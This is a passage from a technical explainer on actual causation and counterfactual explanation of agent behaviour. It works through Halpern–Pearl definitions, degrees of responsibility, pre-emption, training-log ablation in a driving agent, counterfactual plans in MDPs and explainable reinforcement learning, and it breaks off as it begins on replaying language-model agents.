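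All the versions use structural causal models, and only variables with their own equations can be causes. We therefore give each of W, C and R an equation that copies the corresponding report from the background. Let *X* be one or more variables with actual values *x*, and let φ be the result. The expression [*Y* ← *y*]φ means that φ holds after an intervention sets *Y* to *y*.

In the 2005 version, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if it meets these conditions:

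- **AC1:** *X* = *x* and φ are both true in the actual case.
- **AC2(a):** The model's variables divide into a group *Z*, which includes *X*, and a group *S* of side variables. For some values *x*′ and *s*′, [*X* ← *x*′, *S* ← *s*′]¬φ. In words, changing *X* and the side variables makes the result false.
- **AC2(b):** For every part *S*′ of *S* and every part *Z*′ of *Z*, [*X* ← *x*, *S*′ ← *s*′, *Z*′ ← *z*]φ, where *z* stands for actual values. In words, the result stays true while *X* keeps its actual value, even if only some of the side variables change and some variables in *Z* return to their actual values.
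- **AC3:** No smaller part of *X* meets the other conditions.

AC2(b) rules out a supposed cause when the change in outcome is due to the altered circumstances instead. Halpern describes the example that prompted its 2005 wording, in which one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man shoots the prisoner dead with his own gun. The 2001 version counted loading the unused gun as a cause of death, since it would have mattered if the second man had shot and the third had not. The 2005 version also requires that the prisoner still die if the gun is loaded and only the third man's action changes. He would survive in that case, so loading the gun is not a cause.

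For the robot, take φ to be "the robot takes the ramp" and test W:

- AC1 holds, because the knowledge base contained W and the robot took the ramp.
- AC2(a) holds with C as the side variable. If both C and W are absent, the robot takes the corridor.
- AC2(b) holds, because the robot takes the ramp with W and R whether or not C is present.
- AC3 holds, because W is a single fact.

W is therefore a cause, and so is C by the same argument. R is a cause without any change to the other assertions.

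The 2015 version keeps AC1 and AC3 but replaces both parts of AC2 with one condition:

- **AC2, modified:** For some *x*′ and some set *S* of variables with actual values *s*, [*X* ← *x*′, *S* ← *s*]¬φ.

An investigator may now hold other variables at their actual values but may not change them. This makes AC2(b) unnecessary, because AC1 guarantees it when those variables keep their actual values.

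Under this version, neither W nor C alone is a cause, because showing the effect of either would require removing the other too. Removing both makes the robot take the corridor, so the conjunction "W and C" is a cause and each assertion is *part* of it. R is still a cause by itself. These causes match the contrastive sets, {W, C} and {R}. The match holds whenever the decision depends directly on the assertions, with no intermediate variables to freeze.

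The 2005 verdict is closer to ordinary speech, in which the wet floor and the crowd were each a cause. But the 2005 version would give the same verdict for a robot that avoided the corridor only when its knowledge base contained both W and C. Each assertion passes the but-for test for that robot, so each is a cause under both versions, and only the 2015 version distinguishes the two rules. Halpern considers this an arguable advantage of the 2015 version, but also sees an argument for counting each fact as a cause, as the earlier versions do. The 2015 verdict is more useful to someone deciding which report to correct, because it implies that correcting only one would not have changed the route.

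Allowing circumstances that never occurred can also have odd effects. Suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the 2005 version, only the 17 supporters are causes of the victory, but if we add a third candidate who receives no votes, the two opponents become causes as well. If eight supporters had switched to the third candidate, the result would have been 9–2–8, and if an opponent had then switched to the third candidate too, the leaders would have tied at 9. The 2015 version does not allow the eight switches, so the opponents are not causes.

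It is also easier to compute. Checking AC2 is Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the 2005 version and NP-complete in the 2015 version.

Under either version, a cause of one event may not be a cause of that event's effects, so an investigator has to check the whole chain. R is a cause of taking the ramp, since the robot would otherwise have taken the lift. Taking the ramp is a cause of arriving on time, since the corridor would have taken 12 minutes. But R is not a cause of arriving on time, because the lift takes only 9 minutes. In Halpern and Pearl's medical example, a doctor treats Billy's nonfatal disease on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not give him a second dose, which would have killed him. The treatment caused the omission, and the omission caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But the treatment did not cause him to be alive, since he would have lived without it.

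### Degree of responsibility

Even if both R and W are causes, R made the more obvious difference. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* quantifies this difference. Let *k* be the smallest number of other facts that must change for the result to depend on X. The *degree of responsibility* of X is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0 if X is not a cause.

For the ramp, R has a degree of 1, because the decision already depends on it. W has a degree of 1/2, because the decision depends on it only after C is removed. C also has a degree of 1/2. The values add up to 2, so they are not shares of a whole. If eight assertions had each been enough to rule out the corridor, each would have had a degree of 1/8.

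Chockler and Halpern use elections to show how a larger majority lowers each vote's degree of responsibility for the result. In a 6–5 victory, each vote for the winner has a degree of 1. In an 11–0 victory, five other votes must change before any single vote decides the result, so each has a degree of 1/6.

They define *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone knows. Suppose a technician knows that the robot had W and R but thinks C was equally likely to be present or absent. W's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if C was present and 1 if C was absent, so W's degree of blame is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4.

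There is some evidence that people judge responsibility in a similar way. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado on how people assign responsibility to members of a group. In one game, where players had to count triangles, Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements better than a simple counterfactual model did, and better than a model that based responsibility on how far each player's count was from the correct number. These results concern people in groups, so they do not show that 1/2 is the right degree of responsibility for an assertion in a robot's knowledge base.

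### When one assertion blocks another

The robot's rule is "W or C", which does not specify how the program checks the two conditions. Many programming languages check such conditions from left to right and stop at the first true one. A program that works this way finds W and does not check C. If W had been missing, it would have found C and avoided the corridor anyway.

This is *pre-emption*. The standard example has Suzy and Billy throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The but-for test fails for Suzy's throw, although most people would call it the cause. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hits the bottle, and we can do the same for the robot's two checks:

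- *wet check succeeds* = W
- *crowd check succeeds* = C, and the wet check did not succeed
- *avoid corridor* = either check succeeds

In the actual run, the wet check succeeds and the crowd check does not. Under the 2015 version, W is a cause because the robot takes the corridor when we remove W and freeze the crowd check at "did not succeed". Removing C does not change the robot's route, whichever checks we freeze at their actual results, because the wet check has already succeeded.

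The 2005 version gives the same answer for different reasons. W is a cause because it makes a difference when C is absent. Testing C in the same way means removing W, but AC2(b) then requires the robot to avoid the corridor even if the crowd check returns to its actual value. With W removed and the crowd check unsuccessful, the robot takes the corridor, so C is not a cause.

The verdict can therefore depend on how the program implements the rule. Suppose another program computes three flags, for "only wet", "only crowded" and "both", and avoids the corridor if any flag is true. If the first two flags are held at "false", the result depends on W and on C. Halpern analyses a forest fire with the same structure.

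| How the program combines W and C | Causes of avoiding the corridor, 2005 | Causes of avoiding the corridor, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads both in a single step | W; C | W and C together |
| Reads W and stops if it is present | W | W |
| Sets flags for "only wet", "only crowded" and "both" | W; C | W; C |

All three programs choose the same route for every knowledge base, so an investigator needs the code or a trace of the run to tell them apart. More generally, Halpern and Pearl say that a model of pre-emption must include a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. In a shooting, that variable might be the side of the body the bullet entered.

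A programmer could swap the two conditions, making C the cause instead of W, without changing any decision. The order matters for identifying which sensor report stopped the program's search, but not for identifying which reports must change for the robot to take the corridor, since those are W and C in all three programs.

People's judgements fit the verdict on pre-emption, though psychologists cannot yet fully predict them. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes a model in which people imagine removing a possible cause and simulate what would have happened. One group of participants judged whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate, and another judged whether B would have missed the gate without A. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.96 across 18 animations.

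Gerstenberg's model also tests whether a small change to the cause would have altered exactly how the result came about. In one pre-emption clip, ball A knocks ball E through a gate just before ball B would have done so. E would still go through the gate if either A or B were removed, but a small change to A, and not to B, would alter how it does so. Participants gave A the highest ratings, which conflicts with the model's prediction of lower ratings for a cause that did not affect whether the result occurred. Gerstenberg describes judgements about overdetermination as a challenge for future work.

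### Assertions that nobody made

A missing assertion can also affect a decision. Suppose the floor is wet and the corridor crowded, but both sensors fail. The knowledge base contains only R, so the robot takes the corridor and arrives late after 12 minutes. If the knowledge base had also contained W, the robot would have taken the ramp and arrived in 8. The absence of W and the absence of C each pass the but-for test for the late delivery. Halpern proves that a single fact that passes this test is a cause under every version of the definition.

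Treating omitted assertions as causes produces too many causes. The floor sensor did not report W, but neither did the cleaner, the receptionist or anyone else who could have typed it in, so each of those omissions was also a cause. If the robot reads free-text warnings, the list has no limit. The robot would have avoided the corridor if someone had sent the message "fresh paint", "broken glass" or "film crew at work", so the absence of each message was a cause.

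Halpern and Pearl discuss a hospital with 100 doctors, where Billy's own doctor forgets to treat him and the other 99 could have treated him but didn't. Only his doctor's omission is a cause if the model has a variable for that doctor alone, but all 100 omissions are causes if it has a variable for every doctor. They regard this dependence on the model as a strength, because people can then argue about which model is appropriate. But it also lets the modeller decide what can count as a cause, so an investigator who wanted to protect the sensor's manufacturer could leave the sensor out of the model.

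The usual reply appeals to what is normal or expected. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) combined the definition of causation with a theory of defaults because structural equations alone did not match people's judgements. In the later version by Halpern and Hitchcock, the case that shows something to be a cause must be at least as normal as what actually happened. The sensor's failure to report a wet floor is still a cause, because a working sensor is more normal than a failed one. The receptionist's omission is not, because it is less normal for a receptionist to type floor reports into a robot than not to.

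A machine's specification can supply these expectations. If it requires the sensor to report a wet floor within a second, a sensor that fails to do so violates an explicit requirement. An explanation that relies on such expectations should state them, because an investigator who thought the cleaner was responsible for reporting spills would reach a different conclusion.

Expectations also help when an action seems to prevent something that was never going to happen. In an example that Halpern takes from Hitchcock, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, because his survival would have depended on it if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 version, it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Once poisoning counts as abnormal, the antidote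 is neither a cause nor part of one.

But normality does not rule out every unwanted cause. Suppose an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right one, and both tracks are blocked. Under the 2005 version, the switch is a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because it would have mattered if the left track had been clear. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the normality test cannot exclude that case. Under the 2015 version, the switch is not a cause, because the left track cannot be changed from blocked to clear.

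The test may also exclude too much if it is applied strictly. To show that W pre-empted C, the 2015 version used a run in which W was missing and C was present, but the crowd check still did not succeed. The program never behaves that way. Halpern rejects a similar case, in which a train fails to take the left track although the switch points left. If the robot's case is abnormal for the same reason, W no longer qualifies as a cause by itself.

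Structural models have a further difficulty with omissions, because they treat an event and its absence as two values of a variable. Hopkins and Pearl imagine two assassins who shoot a man at the same time. Either shot is enough to kill him. A bystander could have blocked the first assassin's bullet but did not. The man dies if the first assassin shoots and the bystander stays put, or if the second assassin shoots. The first shot and the bystander's inaction play the same role in this equation, but people would call only the shot a cause. Hopkins and Pearl propose recording events as actions in a sequence, so that a definition of causation could distinguish an action from its absence. They leave that definition for later work.

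The human evidence supports treating some omissions as causes. Gerstenberg reports that his model predicted judgements about whether a ball went through a gate because another ball *didn't* hit it. According to the model, people imagine the missing collision and consider whether it would have kept the ball out. The model does not explain how people choose among the countless events that didn't happen. The relevant evidence for that choice is the effect of normality on causal judgements. Halpern (2014) calls this effect well known in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*.

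### Removing experiences from a training log

An agent's training can also affect its decisions. *D'BEAST* treats logged training experiences much as the earlier examples treated assertions. It searches for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal makes a trained driving agent choose another action.

The agent drives in CARLA, a driving simulator. Every 0.2 seconds, it condenses its situation into seven coarse features, such as speed and distance to an object. It then chooses one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. A table holds a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state *s* and action *a*, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest value. A fixed order breaks ties, so the agent is deterministic. During training, each step updated one entry:

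*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The step size α determines how far the entry moves, and γ determines how much future rewards count. If the step ends the episode, the term with γ is zero.

A bad experience is an update that involves an event such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. Because the log contains every update and step size, replaying it from the initial table reproduces the trained agent exactly. The study compares this agent with two others, one produced by a replay that skips the bad experiences and one by a replay that keeps them but removes their penalties. These two changes can have different effects, just as deleting an assertion can differ from negating it.

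Training had six stages, and each version drove from 40 starting positions that training had not used. The final task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked car and a pedestrian. These are the stages in which at least one change significantly reduced the number of successful drives:

| Stage | All experiences | Bad experiences skipped | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
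| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the other three stages, the versions differed by at most two starts. Removing only the penalties did at least as much harm as skipping the experiences. A likely reason is that the agent still learned from the ordinary rewards of those steps, such as the reward for progress, which could make dangerous actions look attractive.

To explain individual decisions, the researchers looked at the last ten choices before an altered version of the agent failed and selected the latest one where the original agent would have acted differently. Removing duplicates left 47 decisions. For each, the search found a group of bad experiences such that removing them or their penalties changed the original agent's choice. In 46 cases, the agent then chose the foil.

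Skipping a single experience was enough to change 25 decisions. In one of them, the agent steered left and braked rather than driving straight on with the throttle open, and it preferred braking by 6.14 points. In training episode 435, driving straight on in that state had taken it off the road. Skipping that experience put driving straight on ahead by 1.49 points. Removing only the experience's penalty left braking ahead by 0.48 points, so the decision did not depend on the penalty alone.

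For the other 22 decisions, the smallest group found to work had at least two members, which resembles the joint effect of W and C. However, the search tried only certain groups, such as all experiences from one episode or all with the same action and event, so a smaller untried group might also have worked.

Removing the same number of randomly chosen bad experiences from elsewhere never changed the decision, which is expected of an agent that uses a table, according to the paper. A more demanding check removed ordinary experiences of the foil in the same state. This changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so bad experiences were not always the only ones that mattered.

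The researchers also tested whether the explained decisions affected driving. In nine valid runs, they let a failing version drive up to the decision and then handed control to the original agent. The original agent reached the goal in three runs. In the other six, the car was one to four steps from leaving the road, too late to recover. Without the experiences that explained the decision, the agent failed in all nine.

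These results have several limits. The researchers trained each stage only once, and many choices in the full task were close to ties, so small edits could easily reverse them. Bad experiences made up 14% to 32% of the updates in each stage, and the researchers did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates to check how much of the overall damage came from losing data alone. Exact replay also requires a table, so an agent that runs on a neural network would need approximate methods.

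Skipping episode 435's accident deletes it from the log but leaves every later experience unchanged. If the car had stayed on the road, the agent might have explored differently afterwards, which would have changed the rest of the log.

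## Alternative actions and whether the goal would still have been reached

The delivery robot took the ramp, and the package arrived within 10 minutes. We can tell from a log whether an agent achieved its goal, but to call one action the reason, we have to compare the run with another in which the agent did not take that action. The result depends on what we replace the action with. If we replace the ramp trip with nothing, the robot never leaves and the delivery fails. The travel times for the other two routes showed that the package would have been late by the corridor but on time by the lift.

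### Deleting actions from a successful run

Liu and Belle (2025), in *What Is a Counterfactual Cause in Action Theories?*, define causes by deletion. They use a version of the situation calculus, McCarthy's logic of actions and the situations that result from them. A run is a sequence of actions, and the goal is false at the start and true at the end. An *achievement cause* is an opening stretch of the run that meets three conditions:

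1. The goal is true at the end of the stretch and stays true after every later action.
2. Deleting the stretch, along with any later actions that then become impossible, leaves the goal false at the end.
3. No shorter opening stretch meets the first two conditions.

In one example, a robot picks up object C, drops it and then picks up object D. Dropping an object breaks it, and the "goal" is that C is broken. The achievement cause consists of picking up C and dropping it. Picking up C does not break it by itself, and picking up D is irrelevant.

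In another example, the goal is to hold C or D, and the robot picks up C and then D. If we delete only the first action, the robot still ends up holding D, so the achievement cause must include both actions. Liu and Belle acknowledge that this may seem wrong, since picking up C had already achieved the goal. This is a case of pre-emption, like the two rocks thrown at the bottle, and they accept that their definition handles such cases badly. An earlier definition by Batusov and Soutchanski uses no counterfactuals and works backwards from the outcome through the recorded actions. Liu and Belle do not think the awkward cases prove either approach better.

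The definition also treats irrelevant actions differently depending on when they occur. If the robot had picked up D first, then picked up and dropped C, the cause of C's breaking would include all three actions, because a cause must be an unbroken sequence starting with the first action.

### Running the other action forward

Deletion shows whether the agent's actions were needed at all. To find out whether a particular alternative would have reached the goal, an investigator can run it forward:

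1. Restore the agent and its environment to their recorded states just before the decision.
2. Replace the agent's output with the other action, which is an intervention.
3. Run the environment to the end of the task.
4. Check whether the goal is true.

If the agent acts again before the task ends, the third step also requires a decision about the agent's later actions. The investigator can keep them as recorded or let the agent choose again in the new circumstances.

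Suppose a vehicle has three steps to travel a distance of 4, and its battery holds 5 units of charge. A fast move covers a distance of 2 and uses 3 units of charge, while a slow move covers 1 and uses 1 unit. If the battery has too little charge for a move, the vehicle stays where it is. The vehicle goes fast on steps 1 and 2, unless its previous step was slow, in which case it goes slow again. It always goes slow on step 3.

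The first fast move takes the vehicle to 2 and leaves 2 units of charge. It tries to go fast again, which needs 3 units, so it does not move. The slow move on step 3 takes it to 3, and it misses the goal by 1. Changing one step at a time gives these results:

| Change | Later actions fixed | Agent decides afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Slow on step 1 | Slow, fast, slow: reaches 4 | Slow, slow, slow: reaches 3 |
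| Slow on step 2 | Fast, slow, slow: reaches 4 | Fast, slow, slow: reaches 4 |
| Fast on step 3 | Fast, fast, fast: reaches 2 | Fast, fast, fast: reaches 2 |

If the later actions stay fixed, going slow on either of the first two steps would have achieved the goal. If the agent chooses its later actions again after the change, only going slow on step 2 would have achieved it. Going slow on step 1 saves enough charge to go fast on step 2, but it also causes the agent to choose slow on step 2, so the vehicle misses the goal with 2 units of charge unused.

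Keeping the later actions fixed is appropriate for judging a list of commands, such as a route that someone uploaded in advance. Letting the agent choose its later actions again is appropriate for judging whether a supervisor should have overridden one move and then handed back control. The statement "It would have reached the goal if it had gone slow on step 1" is true in one sense and false in the other, so an explanation has to specify which sense it uses.

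The new decisions also depend on what is stored in the vehicle's memory. If the supervisor's override reaches the wheels after the program has stored "fast" as its previous step, the vehicle will go fast on step 2 and reach 4 after all.

### Finding the nearest run with a different result

Trying every change by hand works for three steps and two speeds. For longer runs, an explainer needs a definition of the nearest alternative and a way to find it. Belle (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans*, also uses the situation calculus. If the agent has carried out a sequence of actions δ and φ is true afterwards, a counterfactual explanation is another sequence δ′ that meets three conditions:

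- The agent can carry out every action in δ′.
- φ is false after δ′.
- No other such sequence is closer to δ.

The definition works in both directions, so it can also find the nearest plan that turns a failure into a success.

In one of Belle's examples, a robot picks up an object that is not fragile and drops it, and the object stays intact. In the nearest plan that breaks it, the robot also quenches the object between these two actions, cooling it so rapidly that it becomes fragile.

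Belle considers several measures of distance between plans. One is the difference in their lengths, and another is the difference in how many changeable properties, such as "held" or "broken", their actions involve. The second measure alone would also allow a plan in which the robot first picks up and drops some unrelated object, since that involves no new properties, so Belle combines the two.

Even the combined measure does not depend on which actions changed. For the battery vehicle, "slow, slow, fast" reaches 4 and has the same length as the actual run, so by length it is as close to that run as "fast, slow, slow", even though it changes all three actions and "fast, slow, slow" changes only one.

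Belle also covers agents that do not know whether they have reached their goal. Suppose a robot drops an object without knowing that it is glass. The object breaks, but the robot cannot infer this. An explanation can add a missing action, such as checking the material before the drop, or the missing fact that the object is glass. With either addition, the object still breaks, but the robot can infer that it has.

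In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) measure distance by the number of changed actions and look for the best outcome that was possible with at most *k* changes. They use a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each step earns a reward, and the outcome is the total reward.

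Their algorithm starts from the end of the run. Let *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) be the highest expected reward over the last *r* steps, starting in state *s* with at most *c* changes still allowed. At each step there are two options, and *h* is the larger of their values:

- **Keep the recorded action *a*:** *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s*′, *r* − 1, *c*)
- **Switch to the best other action *b*:** *R*(*s*, *b*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *b*) *h*(*s*′, *r* − 1, *c* − 1)

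*R* is the immediate reward, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. *P* is the probability of reaching each *s*′ at that point in the run, given what actually happened. When no changes remain, only the first option is available.

For the battery vehicle, the reward can be the distance covered in each step, and every probability is 0 or 1. With one change allowed, the algorithm compares two ways to begin:

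- Going fast on step 1, as recorded, covers 2 and saves the change for later. The best use of it is to go slow on step 2, after which the last two steps cover 1 each. The total is 4.
- Going slow on step 1 covers 1 and uses up the change. The recorded fast and slow moves then cover 2 and 1. The total is again 4.

In a tie, the algorithm keeps the recorded action, so it returns the change to step 2. That change also works if the vehicle uses its own rule to choose its actions again, but this is a coincidence, because the algorithm never uses that rule. It leaves every action it does not change as recorded.

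Working backwards saves a lot of computation. In a run of 20 steps with 10 possible actions at each step, more than 800,000 action sequences differ from the actual one in at most three places. The algorithm's running time is proportional to *n*²*mTk*, where *n* is the number of states, *m* the number of actions, *T* the number of steps and *k* the maximum number of changed actions. With 20 states and *k* = 3, that product is 240,000. However, the states and actions must come from short lists. For a throttle that can take any value, counting changes would treat a slight adjustment like a complete reversal, so the distance would also have to include the size of each change.

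Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the algorithm to simulated runs and to records of 73 people who had received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was the severity of a patient's symptoms, on five levels, and the action was the theme the therapist chose for the weekly session. Changing up to three themes would have improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only 20% of patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues concluded that most therapists' choices were nearly optimal in retrospect.

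That conclusion is only as reliable as the model, which describes a patient by severity level alone. The model also excludes any theme that no therapist had tried at that level, so it could not have identified an improvement from such a theme.

The suggested changes improved one patient's expected outcome by 9.5%, though nobody can rerun the therapy to check this. The changes clustered around three sessions, the first of which came when the patient had begun to get worse. They mostly replaced work on the patient's thoughts with *behavioural activation*, which encourages rewarding activities. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found this sensible, because work on thoughts is very difficult when symptoms are severe.

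### Random environments

In the therapy study, the algorithm required the probability that a patient would have responded in a particular way to a different theme, given how the same patient responded to the actual one. No number of records is enough to determine this probability.

Suppose that the delivery robot's ramp and lift each have a 50% chance of a long delay. The robot takes the ramp and meets no delay. Three different mechanisms could lie behind these percentages:

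- One fault in the building delays both routes or neither. The lift would have been on time.
- The building can power only one route at a time, so exactly one of them is always delayed. The lift would have been late.
- The delays have separate causes. The lift would have been late with a probability of 50%.

Each trip shows what happened on only one route, and all three mechanisms produce delays on half of the trips by either route. No number of such trips can distinguish the mechanisms, so the counterfactual is *non-identifiable*, meaning that the data are consistent with several answers.

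Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show how easily this happens when there are several possible next states. For a numerical version of their example, take these probabilities:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual action | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Other action | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

A simulator could lay the states' shares end to end and draw a number between 0 and 100 to pick the state. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, a number between 40 and 60 leads to state 2 under the actual action and state 3 under the other action. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the same number leads to state 4 under the other action. Both simulators match the table perfectly, but they differ in which state the other action would have led to.

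The answer "state 3" is also strange, because the other action makes state 3 less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a requirement called *counterfactual stability*. The result may switch from the actual next state to another state only if the other action raises the other state's probability relative to that of the actual state.

The *Gumbel-max model*, which Tsirtsis and colleagues use, satisfies this requirement. It gives each possible next state a score, which is the logarithm of the state's probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score occurs. Over many draws, each state occurs as often as its probability implies. To answer a counterfactual question, an explainer draws random numbers that would have given the actual next state the highest score, then reuses them to recalculate the scores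 with the other action's probabilities. In the example above, the next state would still have been state 2 with a probability of about 77%, and otherwise state 4. A similar reuse of random draws is possible with language models.

Stability is an assumption about the mechanism, and it can be false. The ramp and the lift have identical chances of delay, so the Gumbel-max model always produces the same result for both from the same random numbers. It therefore implies that the lift would certainly have been on time. That is correct if the same fault delays both routes, but not if the delays have separate causes.

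Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the range of answers across all compatible causal models instead of choosing one. In a small example, a system has moved from state 0 to state 1, and the question is where it would have gone if it had started in state 1. Ordinarily, it has a 40% probability of moving from state 1 to state 0 and a 60% probability of moving to state 2. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 35% and 65%. Without any assumptions, each probability could be anything from 0 to 100%.

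Such a range is useless, so Lally and colleagues assume stability and add a second assumption, *counterfactual monotonicity*. It requires that an observed outcome not become less likely in the counterfactual case, and that an outcome that could have occurred but did not not become more likely. In the small example, the two assumptions bring the answer back to exactly 40% and 60%. Lally and colleagues consider monotonicity reasonable and provide formulas for dropping it where an expert disagrees, but the recorded data cannot confirm it.

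The ranges are more informative in some environments than in others. In a navigation task on a grid, the average range was 8 percentage points wide when moves were fairly reliable and 55 when they were not. Lally and colleagues then chose the alternative actions with the best worst-case result within the range. On a simulated sepsis treatment task, these choices had an average worst-case reward of 1,660, compared with −85 for choices based on the Gumbel-max model. This advantage is unsurprising because the method optimises the worst case. The average results were less one-sided. For one sepsis run that had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max choices did better on average, though neither set reliably improved on the original outcome.

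The probabilities usually come from a limited number of records, which adds a second source of error. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) combine both sources of error in one range of models, then look for the fewest action changes whose expected reward reaches a target under every model in that range. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number, so someone relying on it might conclude that one different action would have been enough when two were needed.

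The number of changes needed also depends on the goal. In one run on the grid, the agent ended up in a fire. Changing only its second action, so that it moved back towards the start, would have avoided the fire in most of the counterfactual runs, but none of those runs reached the destination. When Lally and colleagues allowed two changes, they found a plan that reached the destination in over 60% of the counterfactual runs.

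### Asking a planner for the other plan

Some agents compute a whole plan before they act, and their planners can be used to answer "why not B?" Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn the question into a constraint, add it to the planning problem and run the planner again. The user compares the new plan with the original and can then ask about the new plan, which adds further constraints.

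In a study of what people ask about plans, 15 participants saw plans from three settings and asked 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". About 90% of all the questions fitted one of seven contrastive forms. The most common, with 75 questions, was why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out. In another 35, participants asked why the plan used one action rather than another in a particular state.

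In a warehouse example by Krarup and colleagues, two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets, and the best plan takes about 20 time units. A user thinks Jerry should not drive from shelf 4 to shelf 5, so Krarup and colleagues forbid that move and replan. Jerry's route to shelf 6 through shelves 4 and 5 takes 9 units, while the detour the other way round takes 16. The planner can give Tom the job instead, so the original plan is compared with the best plan it can find under the constraint, which may not use Jerry's detour.

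This freedom lets a planner change steps before the action in question, which a forward run keeps fixed. Suppose a user asks the battery vehicle's planner why it did not go fast on step 3. In the forward run, going fast there made the result worse because the battery was too low. A planner that must go fast on step 3 can save charge by going slow on steps 1 and 2, and it reaches 4. A planner that must go slow on step 1 can go fast on step 2, which the vehicle's own rule would not do. Replanning shows whether any good plan contains B, but not what this agent would have achieved by switching to B during the original run.

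Krarup and colleagues also point out that planners often return a valid plan that is not the best one, and sometimes find none. If the planner finds no plan with the alternative action B, it may have run out of time or memory, so this does not prove that B would have made the goal impossible. If it does find one, the new plan may be better than the original, in which case the user has found a flaw in the original plan rather than a reason for it.

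### Learned models of what actions lead to

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning have no planner and no model of their environment. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives such an agent a separate causal model for explaining its actions. In this *action influence model*, each link between two variables is associated with an action. For an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, the action "build supply depot" affects the number of supply depots, which affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. A person draws the links beforehand, and the method uses the agent's training records to learn the equations that relate the variables.

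To answer "why not build barracks?", the method follows the links from each action to the goal and uses the equations to simulate the action not taken. It then reports where the actual and simulated cases differ. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot and the simulated case has three. The explanation is that building a supply depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to destroy enemy units and buildings.

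This shows a user what the agent was missing, but not that building barracks would have led to a worse result. In the example, the actual and simulated cases have the same numbers of destroyed units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the game, asked "why" and "why not" questions, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

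| Explanations | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| Action influence model with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Action influence model | 10.90 |

Participants given explanations from the standard action influence model scored significantly higher than those given no explanations and those given lists of relevant variables. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the latter two groups gained little from their guesses. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. The study measured how well people could anticipate what the agent would do, not whether they could judge what another action would have achieved.

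The equations are also approximations. When Madumal and colleagues used them to predict the agents' actions, the best version was right 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose actions vary continuously.

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), collected 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about the StarCraft agent's behaviour. Most referred to a future action that depended on the current one. One participant wrote that the agent would train marines right away so it could attack the enemy. The paper adds such later actions to its generated explanations, using a neural network that learns which actions tend to follow. In a study with 90 people, the new explanations led to better results than two alternatives.

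Explanations of this kind assume that the agent will go on to take the later action. If the agent had not trained the marines, it might have been unable to carry out a recorded order to attack. An investigator who removed the training but kept the later actions fixed would be testing a plan that the agent had no reason to follow.

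## Replaying language-model agents whose runs do not repeat exactly

To see what would have followed from a different action, an investigator has to run the agent again. If the agent relies on a language model, the rerun may differ from the original even if the investigator changes nothing. So when the investigator changes one thing and gets a different result, the cause could be the change or ordinary variation between runs.

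A language-model agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a text, the *context*, which contains the instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes the next action, such as a web search. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the context and sends the longer context back to the model.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

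A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it writes. It uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. At *temperature 0*, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it draws a token at random, using a pseudo-random number generator that starts from a seed. In both cases, the weights, the context and the seed should determine the text, so in principle the agent is deterministic, with the seed as part of its stored state.

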